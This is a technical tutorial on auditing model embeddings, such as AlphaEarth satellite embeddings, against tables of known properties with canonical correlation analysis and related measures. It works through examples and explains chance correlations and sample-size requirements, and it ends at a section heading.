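# Auditing multimodal models by aligning their representations with structured data

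## What it means to audit a representation with structured data

Machine-learning models convert inputs such as text, images and sound into long lists of unlabeled numbers. Each list is called a representation. Auditing a representation with structured data means finding out what information its numbers contain. The auditor collects known facts about the same inputs in a table, with one row per input, and measures how closely the numbers and the facts vary together. The usual tool is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method that finds the weighted sums of two sets of variables that correlate most with each other.

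Satellite data give a compact example. AlphaEarth Foundations, a model that Google DeepMind (2025) uses to produce yearly maps of the land surface, compresses a year of observations of each ten-metre square into 64 numbers. Rahman (2026), in *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, took these numbers at points on a regular grid across the contiguous United States for the years 2017 to 2023, about 12.1 million samples in all. Beside each sample he set 26 measured quantities, among them air temperature, elevation and the greenness of the vegetation. Nothing marks any of the 64 numbers as a temperature or a height, so whether the measured quantities are in there at all is something he had to establish by comparison. The paired data have this layout (the values are invented):

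| Place | Number 1 | Number 2 | … | Number 64 | Temperature (°C) | Elevation (m) | Greenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −0.21 | … | 0.05 | 8 | 1,900 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 | … | −0.11 | 12 | 1,100 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.15 | … | 0.08 | 11 | 1,250 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.17 | … | 0.01 | 17 | 200 | 0.70 |

### The terms, on this example

A model here is a neural network, a program that computes outputs from inputs using many internal numbers set by training. AlphaEarth has 480 million of these numbers, according to *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues, 2026). The network computes in layers, each of which produces new numbers from those of the layer before. The encoder is the part that turns one kind of input, here a year of satellite observations, into a vector, which is an ordered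 list of numbers. A vector produced at any layer is a representation. An embedding is a representation that the model outputs to summarise a whole input, such as the 64 numbers for place A in a given year. *Earth Embeddings* (Stewart, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense for vectors that summarise locations, image patches or pixels.

A multimodal model combines more than one kind of signal. Familiar examples pair images with text, but AlphaEarth is also multimodal. According to *Subsurface Property Mapping using Google AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026), it was trained to reconcile optical imagery, radar, topography, laser height measurements, climate records, gravity signals, land-cover maps and text tied to places.

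The right side of the table is the structured data, which has one row per input and named columns whose meaning the auditor knows in advance.

Covariance measures whether two columns of numbers rise and fall together. For columns $x$ and $y$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ over $n$ rows,

$$\operatorname{cov}(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y}).$$

The covariance between number 1 and temperature in the four invented rows is about 0.33. This value depends on units (in Fahrenheit it would be 0.59), so we divide it by the standard deviations of the two columns. The result is the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1 and is 0.90 here on either temperature scale. Four rows are far too few to support any conclusion.

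A linear map computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs, such as $w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + \dots + w_{64}z_{64}$, with fixed weights. It includes no squares, thresholds or products of different coordinates. A probe is a small predictor trained to recover a known property, such as temperature, from a frozen representation, meaning that the model itself is left unchanged. Probes can be linear or nonlinear, and El Moussaoui's group used both kinds on AlphaEarth: ridge regression, a linear map with a penalty on large weights, and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

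### The steps of an audit

The auditor first chooses inputs, which limit every later claim. If all the pixels come from one plateau, elevation varies too little to show correlations. Neighbouring pixels are also nearly identical, which makes a sample look larger than it is. For a small audit of AlphaEarth over the United Kingdom, van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026), in *NeurEO*, drew 100 sites at least 30 km apart and took a 128-by-128-pixel patch at each. The sample has about 1.6 million pixels, but they cover only 100 separate areas.

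The next step is extraction, in which the auditor runs the encoder on each input and records the vector at the chosen layer. With AlphaEarth, the auditor can download the finished embeddings instead of running the encoder, but has no access to the intermediate layers.

Building the table takes more judgement. Rahman drew elevation from a radar survey flown on the Space Shuttle, greenness from a NASA satellite instrument and air temperature from a gridded climate dataset, and he matched the yearly quantities to the year of each embedding. Nobody computed these products from the embeddings, but they are less independent of the model's training, which included topography and climate records. A strong match with elevation therefore shows that the model retained information it was trained on, which is a weaker finding than if it had inferred elevation from images alone.

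A table can also come from the inputs themselves. Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, audited a text encoder on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online forum posts on 20 topics. Each column of their table was a word, and each cell held a score that is high when the word is frequent in one document and rare in the others.

Then the auditor aligns the two sides. The simplest way is to correlate every embedding coordinate with every column, which in Rahman's case means 64 × 26 = 1,664 correlations. CCA instead finds one set of weights for the embedding coordinates and another for the table's columns that make the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With 64 coordinates and ten columns, as in the British audit, it yields ten pairs. Each set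 of weights is a canonical direction, and the correlation between the two sums in a pair is a canonical correlation.

A method that searches for the largest correlation will find a fairly large one even in noise, so its results need to be tested. Wu's group describe a permutation test that repeatedly shuffles the rows of one side and reruns the analysis. Shuffling destroys the pairing between the two sides but leaves each side's internal structure intact, so the correlations worth keeping are those clearly larger than the ones found in the shuffled data. The group also scored their fits on held-out documents.

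In the last step, interpretation, the auditor names a direction. In the newsgroup audit, one direction set words such as "windows" and "graphics" against "disk" and "scsi" (a type of connector for drives). The analysis returned only a list of weights, which Wu and colleagues interpreted as separating posts about operating systems and graphics from posts about hardware.

### Recoverable, arranged, used

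Researchers in this area tend to conflate three questions: whether a property can be recovered from the representation, how it is arranged there, and whether the model uses it.

Alignment directly measures linear recoverability. The square of a canonical correlation equals the share of variance ($R^2$) in a weighted sum of the table's columns that the best linear probe would recover from the embedding, on the data used for the fit. The weighted sum may blend several columns, so a high value does not mean that any single column, such as temperature, is well recovered. Recoverability also depends on the kind of probe. Rahman used random forests rather than CCA, and they recovered 12 of the 26 quantities with an $R^2$ above 0.90. For annual precipitation they reached 0.83, while a larger neural network reached 0.92 from the same 64 numbers. A low score can therefore mean that the information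 is missing or that the probe was too simple to recover it.

Arrangement is whether a property sits in one coordinate of the vector, lies along a direction that combines many, or is entangled with other properties. A property that is easy to recover can still be hard to locate. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, examined embeddings of the area in California burned by the 2021 Dixie Fire and found the burn scar spread over many of the 128 coordinates, with no single one corresponding to it. On a tile of Iowa farmland, they found a coordinate that separates crops well but has no single meaning: 93% of the pixels with the lowest 2% of values were corn, and 68% of those with the highest 2% were built-up land. Rahman had similar difficulty identifying the quantity each coordinate mainly tracks, as rank correlation and random forests agreed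 for only 11 of the 64 coordinates.

CCA partly addresses this problem, since it returns directions and does not assume that properties line up with coordinates. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) points out that coordinate-by-coordinate analysis cannot show whether the space as a whole supports the operations that would make it useful, such as combining properties. A list of canonical directions does not show this either.

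A correlation between a representation and a table cannot show whether the model uses a property, because that is a causal question. Temperature might be recoverable from a middle layer only because the later layers depend on vegetation, which varies with temperature. Testing whether the model uses temperature requires changing the representation and checking whether the output changes. This test is impossible with a downloaded embedding, because there are no later encoder layers for the change to affect. One can then only test whether a predictor built on the embedding uses the property.

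Young and Keshav ran a test of this last sort. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a few active features out of a large learned set, and removed the features they had associated with fire. The accuracy of a linear probe for burned ground fell by 19 percentage points, while removing equally many random features made no measurable difference. They take this as evidence that the embedding represents fire through these features, and that the features don't merely correlate with it. That seems a fair conclusion about how information is arranged in the embedding. But the researchers had trained the probe themselves, so its loss of accuracy doesn't show how the original model used information about fire while computing the embedding.

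### Only what has a column

An audit of this kind can find only attributes that have a column in the table. If Rahman had left out soil acidity, no amount of computation would have revealed it. This limit is easy to forget when a results page lists many strong correlations.

A missing column can also mislead, because the audit may attribute what that column would have measured to another one. One of AlphaEarth's coordinates correlates at 0.78 with annual precipitation in Rahman's data, at 0.76 with leaf area and at −0.70 with elevation, and he labels it a precipitation coordinate. Without a precipitation column, the same procedure would have labelled it a leaf-area coordinate, based on a correlation nearly as strong.

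A low score may also be due more to the measurements in the table than to the model. Rahman's soil moisture column comes from a grid with cells 11 km across, far coarser than the embeddings, and he attributes the poor recovery of slope direction to sampling at a one-kilometre scale.

It helps to ask how much of the embedding the table explains, as well as how well the embedding predicts the table. Temperature could be almost perfectly recoverable from the 64 numbers and still explain only a small part of their variation. In the British data, van der Plas and colleagues used linear regression to predict the embedding from nine land-cover classes and elevation, and those ten columns explained 46% of its variance on average. The other 54% is a mixture of things missing from the table, nonlinear relations, and noise, in proportions that can't be determined from the audit.

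Methods that start without a table mostly postpone the need for structured data. Young and Keshav trained their sparse autoencoder on embeddings alone, and it produced 1,024 unnamed features. To learn that 32 of them tracked fire, they needed a map of the burned ground, which served as a column added after training. They used the map to compare how active each feature was on burned and unburned pixels in the years before and after the fire.

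The older way to judge an embedding is to train a predictor for some practical target and report its accuracy. El Moussaoui and colleagues did this for farmland in Morocco. Their classifiers distinguished four types of land cover with an accuracy of 0.91 using AlphaEarth embeddings, close to the 0.93 they reached using series of conventional satellite measurements. This accuracy is what matters to someone who needs a land-cover map. It shows that the embeddings can predict the four classes, but not what else they encode or which part of them the classifiers used. Young and Keshav argue that task accuracy therefore does not help a scientist who wants to know whether an embedding encodes some other phenomenon. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) similarly argues that, for models that turn map coordinates into vectors, benchmark scores do not explain why an embedding does well or when it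 will fail on a new task.

Auditing a representation overlaps with measuring task accuracy, since a probe's score on one column is itself a task accuracy. But in an audit, the auditor chooses the columns and can include properties that no intended task requires, such as a patient's sex or a speaker's accent. The auditor also examines these properties together to see which ones share a direction in the representation.

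### Where the method comes from

The statistician Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936 as a general way to relate two sets of variables. From 2016 researchers applied it to word vectors, the embeddings of single words, by pairing them with tables of linguistic properties. In 2017 researchers applied it to the layers of neural networks, using a variant that first discards the directions along which a representation barely varies. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, recount the early finding that networks trained from different random starting points arrive at similar representations, and that their lower layers settle first. That work compared networks with each other rather than with a table of known facts. Wu and colleagues present their newsgroup audit as a repurposing of that work, in which they replace the second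 network with interpretable variables and compare these with a model's final embeddings. The British satellite audit uses the same design but draws it from neuroscience, where researchers had long used CCA to relate the activity of groups of neurons to other measurements.

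## How canonical correlation analysis works

Let $X$ be the matrix of embeddings, with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each of $p$ coordinates. Let $Y$ be the structured data for the same inputs, with $q$ columns. In Rahman's AlphaEarth data, $p$ is 64 and $q$ is 26. CCA finds weights $a$ for the columns of $X$ and $b$ for the columns of $Y$. The weighted sums $Xa$ and $Yb$ are called canonical variates, and each is a column with one value per input.

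### The objective

Suppose that every column has mean zero. Three matrices then hold all the covariances that matter:

$$\Sigma_{XX}=\tfrac1n X^\top X,\qquad \Sigma_{YY}=\tfrac1n Y^\top Y,\qquad \Sigma_{XY}=\tfrac1n X^\top Y.$$

The first contains the covariances among the embedding coordinates, with their variances on the diagonal. The second does the same for the table, and the third relates each coordinate to each column. The correlation between the two weighted sums is

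$$\rho(a,b)=\frac{a^\top\Sigma_{XY}\,b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_{XX}\,a}\;\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma_{YY}\,b}}.$$

The numerator is the covariance of the two sums and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. CCA picks the $a$ and $b$ that make this fraction largest. Multiplying $a$ by ten does not change the fraction, so analysts usually fix the scale by giving each sum a variance of 1.

Each later pair of variates maximises the same fraction while staying uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. Standard CCA uses only weighted sums, but kernel and deep variants allow nonlinear functions.

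### Solving it

The problem has an exact solution. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) reduce it to a singular value decomposition in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. This standard factorisation splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The procedure has four steps.

1. **Centre.** Subtract its mean from every column of $X$ and $Y$.
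2. **Whiten each side.** Multiply $X$ by $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$ and $Y$ by $\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$. Here $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix that gives $\Sigma$ when multiplied by itself, and $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is its inverse. After this step each side consists of uncorrelated columns with variance 1.
3. **Decompose.** The covariance between the whitened sides is $K=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$. Write it as $K=U D V^\top$. The diagonal entries of $D$, the singular values $\rho_1\ge\rho_2\ge\dots$, are the canonical correlations.
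4. **Map back.** The columns $u_i$ of $U$ and $v_i$ of $V$ are weights for the whitened data. The weights for the original columns are $a_i=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}u_i$ and $b_i=\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}v_i$.

This works because substituting $u=\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}a$ and $v=\Sigma_{YY}^{1/2}b$ turns the objective into $u^\top K v/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, whose largest value is the largest singular value of $K$. The later singular vectors are perpendicular to the earlier ones, so $a_i^\top\Sigma_{XX}\,a_j=u_i^\top u_j=0$ and the variates are uncorrelated, as the objective requires.

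Whitening matters because raw covariances depend on units and spread. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) works through a small example by hand. The largest cross-covariance is 1.5, but it involves a variable with a variance of 9, and the corresponding correlation is only 0.5. The first canonical correlation is 0.61.

As Lu and colleagues state, there are at most as many nonzero canonical correlations as there are columns on the narrower side. Rahman's data would give up to 26. An exactly redundant column adds no further pair, as when a table lists temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. It also leaves $\Sigma_{YY}$ without an inverse, so the auditor has to drop one of the two temperature columns before running the analysis. The sign of a pair is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both $a_i$ and $b_i$ leaves the correlation unchanged.

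### Two coordinates and one column

Take an embedding with two coordinates, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with variance 1, that correlate 0.8 with each other. A table column $y$, also with variance 1, correlates 0.6 with $z_1$ and 0.2 with $z_2$. Then

$$\Sigma_{XX}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{XY}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{YY}=1.$$

The whitening matrix for the embedding, and the whitened cross-covariance, are

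$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.49&-0.75\\-0.75&1.49\end{pmatrix},\qquad K\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.75\\-0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

A matrix with one column has one singular value, which is the length of that column. Here the length is $\sqrt{0.578}\approx0.76$, and this is the canonical correlation. It is higher than either single correlation, 0.6 or 0.2.

Ordinary regression gives the same answer. The weights that best predict $y$ from the two coordinates are

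$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XY}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.2\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.22\\-0.78\end{pmatrix},$$

and the share of variance they explain is $R^2=1.22\times0.6-0.78\times0.2\approx0.58$, the square of 0.76. The canonical weights from step 4 are the same two numbers divided by 0.76, which makes the variance of the variate 1.

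Much of the variation in $z_1$ is unrelated to $y$, and $z_2$ shares a good deal of it. The second weight is negative, even though $z_2$ correlates positively with $y$, because subtracting some of $z_2$ removes this shared variation. An auditor therefore cannot infer from a weight alone how a coordinate relates to a property, so analysts also compute the loading, which is the correlation between a coordinate and the variate.

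If the table gains a second column with variance 1 and no correlation with anything else, $K$ gains a column of zeros, and the canonical correlations become 0.76 and 0. The embedding is as informative about $y$ as before, but the mean canonical correlation falls to 0.38.

When both sides have several columns, the two sides can be strongly related even if every individual correlation is weak. In another of Graf's examples, each side has two uncorrelated variables, and each variable on one side correlates 0.4 with each variable on the other. The sum of the two variables on one side correlates 0.8 with the sum on the other, while the differences are uncorrelated. If every 0.4 were a 0.6, the first canonical correlation would be 1.2, so no single set of rows could have produced those correlations. An auditor may get such a result when missing values cause each correlation to be computed on different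 rows.

### Regression and class labels as special cases

With a single table column, CCA reduces to multiple regression. $K$ is then a single column whose squared length is the regression's $R^2$, and the canonical weights are proportional to the regression weights. Running CCA on one column at a time would therefore duplicate a set of linear probes. When CCA is run on several columns jointly, it also finds which combination of them to predict.

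The other familiar case is a table of class labels. Each class has a column that contains 1 for inputs in the class and 0 for the rest, a format called one-hot encoding. The entries in each row sum to 1, so the other columns determine the last one, and $k$ classes yield at most $k-1$ canonical correlations. The 20 topics of the newsgroup collection would yield at most 19.

Fix some weights $a$ for the embedding. The best prediction of $Xa$ from the labels is the average of $Xa$ within each class. The squared correlation is therefore the variance $B$ of those class averages divided by the total variance, which is $B$ plus the variance $W$ within classes:

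$$\rho^2=\frac{B}{B+W},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{B}{W}=\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating classes, finds the direction with the largest $B/W$. Because $B/W$ increases with $\rho$, canonical correlation analysis finds the same directions. If two equally common classes have averages of $-1$ and $1$ along some direction and a variance of 1 within each class, then $B/W=1$ and $\rho\approx0.71$. Classes can therefore overlap considerably even when the canonical correlation seems high.

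### Why linear changes make no difference

Replace $X$ with $XA$, where $A$ is any invertible $p\times p$ matrix. The new coordinates might be rotated, stretched or mixed versions of the old ones. Any weighted sum of the old coordinates is still available, because

$$Xa=(XA)(A^{-1}a),$$

and any weighted sum of the new coordinates, $(XA)c$, is a weighted sum of the old ones with weights $Ac$. The two representations offer exactly the same set of candidate variates. The objective and the conditions on later pairs depend only on the variates, so the maximum at each stage is the same. The canonical correlations do not change, and the weights change from $a_i$ to $A^{-1}a_i$. The same argument applies to the table, and centring removes any added constant.

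*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats each coordinate of a layer as a vector with one entry per input, and the layer as the subspace that these vectors span. An invertible linear transformation of the layer changes the spanning vectors but not the subspace. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the embedding's subspace and the table's subspace, so a correlation of 0.76 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees. Software can compute the correlations without inverting a covariance matrix, because they are the singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$, where the columns of $Q_X$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the embedding's subspace and the columns of $Q_Y$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the table's.

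The result does not depend on the table's units or on how training happened to orient the encoder's coordinates, which is mostly convenient for an audit. An auditor can therefore compare two encoders against the same table even if none of their coordinates correspond.

Another argument for ignoring invertible linear transformations, as CCA does, is based on how networks compute. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) presents this argument before disputing it. Many layers begin by multiplying their input by a weight matrix $W$. If the representation changes from $X$ to $XA$ and the weights change from $W$ to $A^{-1}W$, the product stays the same, and so does everything the network does afterwards. On this view, the differences that CCA ignores don't affect the network's output.

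Their objection is that the scale of a direction carries information, and CCA discards it. In the example above, the coordinates can be rewritten as a sum, $s=z_1+z_2$, and a difference, $d=z_1-z_2$, which are uncorrelated with each other:

| Direction | Share of the embedding's variance | Correlation with $y$ | Contribution to $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 90% | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| $d$ | 10% | 0.63 | 0.40 |

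More than two thirds of the explained variance comes from a direction that holds a tenth of the embedding's variance. If $d$ were a thousand times smaller, its weight would be a thousand times larger and the canonical correlation would still be 0.76. Kornblith and colleagues point out that networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions, and that distances between inputs depend mainly on those directions. Training is also sensitive to scale, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, progresses fastest along high-variance directions.

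Both positions are reasonable, depending on the auditor's question. If an auditor wants to know whether someone could extract a patient's sex from an embedding, a faint direction is as good as a strong one, provided the stored numbers are precise enough. But a canonical correlation doesn't measure how prominent sex is in the embedding.

Directions that barely vary also cause practical trouble, because whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation. This magnifies the noise in those directions and makes overfitting worse. A common remedy, the canonical ridge, adds a constant to every variance before whitening. With a constant of 0.2 on the embedding side, the regression weights in the example shrink from 1.22 and −0.78 to 0.70 and −0.30, and the correlation between the variates falls slightly, to 0.73. But the singular value from step 3 is now 0.60. As Kornblith and colleagues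 warn, the singular values of the ridge version are no longer correlations, so the auditor has to compute the correlation between the variates separately.

### Reducing many correlations to one score

Researchers often want a single number for each layer or model. The choice of summary can change the ranking, as the example with two columns already shows:

| Score | Calculation | Value in the example |
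|---|---|---|
| First correlation | $\rho_1$ | 0.76 |
| Mean | average of the $\rho_i$ | 0.38 |
| Mean square | average of the $\rho_i^2$ | 0.29 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | mean after dropping faint directions | 0.38 |
| SVCCA, keeping 90% of variance | mean after dropping faint directions | 0.42 |
| Projection-weighted, by embedding | average weighted by each variate's share in the embedding | 0.30 |
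| Projection-weighted, by table | average weighted by each variate's share in the table | 0.38 |

The first canonical correlation measures only the strongest match between the representations and the structured data. It suits an auditor looking for any sign of a property, but it is also the measure that chance inflates most.

The mean canonical correlation weights every pair equally, so it is higher when many pairs are strongly correlated. Adding irrelevant columns lowers it, so auditors can only compare means from tables of the same width and content.

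Squaring favours a few strong matches over many moderate ones. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean as two correlations of 0.5, but their mean square is 0.41 rather than 0.25. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean square equals the $R^2$ of a linear regression that predicts the whitened columns of the narrower side from the other side. Whitening gives the small difference between two columns that rise and fall together, such as daily maximum and minimum temperature, as much weight as everything they have in common.

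The sum of the squared correlations, known as Pillai's trace, stays at 0.58 when the irrelevant column is added. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists Pillai's trace among several classical summaries that researchers had not used to compare neural representations.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) deals with faint directions by removing them beforehand. Raghu and colleagues take the singular value decomposition of each centred matrix and keep only the leading directions, enough to account for 99% of its variance. They then run CCA on what remains and average the correlations:

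$$\bar\rho_{\text{SVCCA}}=\frac{1}{\min(k_X,k_Y)}\sum_i\rho_i,$$

where $k_X$ and $k_Y$ are the numbers of directions kept. Their evidence that little is lost comes from image classifiers. In a layer of 512 units, the 25 directions that best matched a second network, trained from a different random start, supported nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer.

A network may still need different information for its task than an auditor is looking for. In the example, SVCCA with a 90% threshold keeps $s$ and drops $d$, which lowers the correlation with $y$ from 0.76 to 0.42. Although less information is now recoverable, the mean correlation rises from 0.38 to 0.42 because only one pair is left to average.

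The truncation also makes units matter again. In the four invented rows at the start, the variance of elevation, in square metres, is about 17 million times that of greenness. A 99% rule applied to those raw columns would keep elevation and discard temperature and greenness, so an auditor should give every column a variance of 1 before truncating a table.

The maximum score is hard to reach in practice. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained two language models on the same Wikipedia text, varying only their random starting values. The SVCCA score between the models never rose much above 0.64. Saphra and Lopez treated 0.64 as the practical maximum for their other comparisons.

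Projection-weighted CCA keeps every direction but counts the faint ones less. Morcos and colleagues had noticed that many of the correlations between a layer and its own final state were still changing after the network's accuracy had settled, and they concluded that the directions involved were probably noise. Their score is

$$\rho_{\text{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\left|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\right|,$$

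where $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical variate of one side and $x_j$ is the $j$-th original column of that side. The weight $\alpha_i$ is large when a variate accounts for much of the original data. In simulations that mixed shared dimensions with unshared noise, the plain mean fell steeply as noise dimensions were added, SVCCA fell less, and the projection-weighted score hardly moved.

In the running example, the embedding's first variate gets a weight of 0.4 and the second, which matches nothing in the table, gets 0.6. If the table supplies the weights instead, the two variates count equally. The score is therefore asymmetric, and a paper that reports it should specify which side supplied the weights. The score also depends on the choice of coordinates, so it lacks the invariance of CCA.

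Kornblith and colleagues prove that squaring both the correlations and the products $\langle h_i,x_j\rangle$ turns the embedding-weighted score into the share of the embedding's variance that a regression on the table explains. The 46% in the British satellite audit is the same kind of figure. In the example, $y$ and its companion column explain only 20% of the embedding's variance, while the embedding explains 58% of the variance in $y$.

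These formulas weight the full embedding only when it has no more dimensions than the table has columns. In the British audit, they would give no weight to any part of the embedding outside the ten variates.

### Comparing overall geometry instead

Two other methods start from the relations between inputs. Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, computes how similar each input is to every other input according to one representation. It repeats this for the second representation and then compares the two sets of similarities. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does the same with a particular choice of formula. When similarity is the dot product of two centred rows, CKA equals

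$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it by one constant, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching one direction changes it, because directions count in proportion to their variance.

CKA between the two coordinates and the single column $y$ is 0.22. The faint direction $d$ accounts for 20% of CKA's numerator, compared with 69% of the $R^2$.

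Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image classifiers of identical design, trained from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one in the same position. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with CKA, 11.1% with projection-weighted CCA and 1.4% with the mean canonical correlation. On Transformers, the design behind most language models, every CCA-based measure scored above 75%, while CKA scored between 73.6% and 95.6%, depending on which of four points in each layer the researchers read out. At one of those points, the mean square canonical correlation scored 95.3% and CKA 86.0%.

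This is good evidence for preferring CKA when comparing networks, at least for image classifiers of that kind. It is less relevant to an audit against a table, where the auditor wants to know which named properties a linear predictor could recover. CKA and representational similarity analysis return a similarity score without weights, so an auditor who gets 0.22 has no direction to examine and cannot tell which columns produced the match. Both also depend on the table's units, so elevation in metres would dominate unless the auditor rescaled the columns first.

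## Telling real alignment from chance and confounding

Canonical correlation analysis can find a strong match between an embedding and an unrelated table. Suppose an auditor embeds 1,000 documents with an encoder that outputs 768 numbers for each, and pairs the embeddings with a single column of random numbers. On average, the best weighted sum of the 768 coordinates will explain 77% of the variance in the random column, for a canonical correlation of about 0.88.

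### How much correlation noise produces

This figure comes from counting dimensions. The random column is a vector with 1,000 entries, and centring leaves 999 dimensions in which it can point. The embedding's coordinates span 768 of them. A random vector favours no direction, so on average every dimension holds an equal share of its squared length. The expected share inside the embedding's subspace is

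$$\mathbb{E}[R^2]=\frac{p}{n-1}=\frac{768}{999}\approx0.77.$$

When the number of coordinates reaches $n-1$, the subspace they span fills the whole space and $R^2$ is 1. With 769 documents, a 768-coordinate embedding would match any column perfectly, even one of random numbers.

A wider table makes this worse, because the analysis can also choose which combination of columns to match. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis*, give a formula for the range in which most of the sample correlations between two unrelated sets of variables fall. For 1,000 documents and 26 random columns, the width of Rahman's table, that range runs from about 0.79 to 0.94. Even the weakest of the 26 correlations would look like a finding. The chance level falls slowly as inputs are added:

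| Inputs | Typical correlation with one random column | First correlation with 26 random columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

When the representation and the structured data together have more than $n-1$ dimensions, where $n$ is the number of documents, their subspaces must intersect, so some canonical correlations equal exactly 1. With 780 documents, the 768 coordinates and 26 columns have 794 dimensions in a space of 779, so at least 15 canonical correlations are 1 whatever the data.

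Choosing a different summary score does not solve the problem. Kornblith and colleagues prove that once a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, any measure that ignores invertible linear changes gives the same result for all such representations of full rank. For example, if $X$ and $X'$ are invertible $n\times n$ matrices, then $X'=X(X^{-1}X')$, so each is an invertible linear change of the other. Under such a measure, a trained encoder's output and a matrix of random numbers would get the same score against any table. Some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has examples, so an auditor could need more inputs than the network was trained on to avoid this. The theorem does not apply to CKA, which does not ignore all invertible linear changes.

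### Sample size and the stability of directions

Even when the two sides really are related, the sample correlation is too high, and the estimated directions can be badly wrong. Bykhovskaya and Gorin analyse the case in which one pair of variates is truly correlated and everything else is noise. Their formulas give a detection threshold of about 0.30 for 2,000 inputs, 768 coordinates and 26 columns. If the true correlation is below this threshold, the first sample correlation stays at the noise level, and Bykhovskaya and Gorin expect the estimated directions to be almost unrelated to the true ones.

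If the true correlation is 0.5, the first sample correlation will be about 0.75, which is distinguishable from the 0.71 that noise produces. But over those 2,000 inputs, the estimated variate on the embedding side correlates only about 0.65 with the true variate. On the table side the correlation is 0.93, because 26 weights are easier to estimate than 768. An auditor could therefore have a fair idea of which combination of properties is present but a poor estimate of where it lies in the embedding.

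Adding inputs fixes this only if their number grows faster than the number of dimensions. With 20,000 inputs, the sample correlation in this example falls to 0.53 and the embedding-side figure rises to 0.95. An auditor who observes a correlation of 0.75 can also invert the formulas to estimate that the true value is near 0.5. Bykhovskaya and Gorin derive the formulas for normally distributed data, but their simulations with uniform and heavy-tailed noise gave nearly the same angles.

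Researchers who relate brain scans to behaviour have met the same problem. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, generated synthetic datasets with a known relation and checked how well CCA recovered it. For a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 samples per variable, counting the variables on both sides, to reach 90% power and keep the errors in the correlation, weights and loadings below 10%. By that rule, an audit with 768 coordinates and 26 columns needs almost 40,000 inputs, though it would need fewer if the true correlation were stronger.

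They saw the same pattern in real data after reducing each side to 100 variables. With roughly 1,000 people from the Human Connectome Project, about five per variable, the relation was significant in a permutation test, but the weights differed greatly between separate groups of participants. With 20,000 people from the UK Biobank, the weights were nearly identical across groups. They also collected 100 published analyses and found that the number of samples per variable alone predicted the reported correlations with an $R^2$ of 0.83, which makes it unlikely that those correlations mostly reflected brains and behaviour.

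A large sample does not guarantee stability either. In a study of more than 9,000 children, *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* found a significant relation between cortical thickness and a behaviour checklist (canonical correlation 0.13), but it was not consistently stable or reproducible. The relation between cortical thickness and cognitive test scores (0.21) was stable and reproducible.

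These sample sizes also assume independent rows. The British satellite audit has about 22,000 pixels per variable but only 1.4 separate areas per variable, and its effective sample size per variable is between these two figures.

### Fewer dimensions or smaller weights

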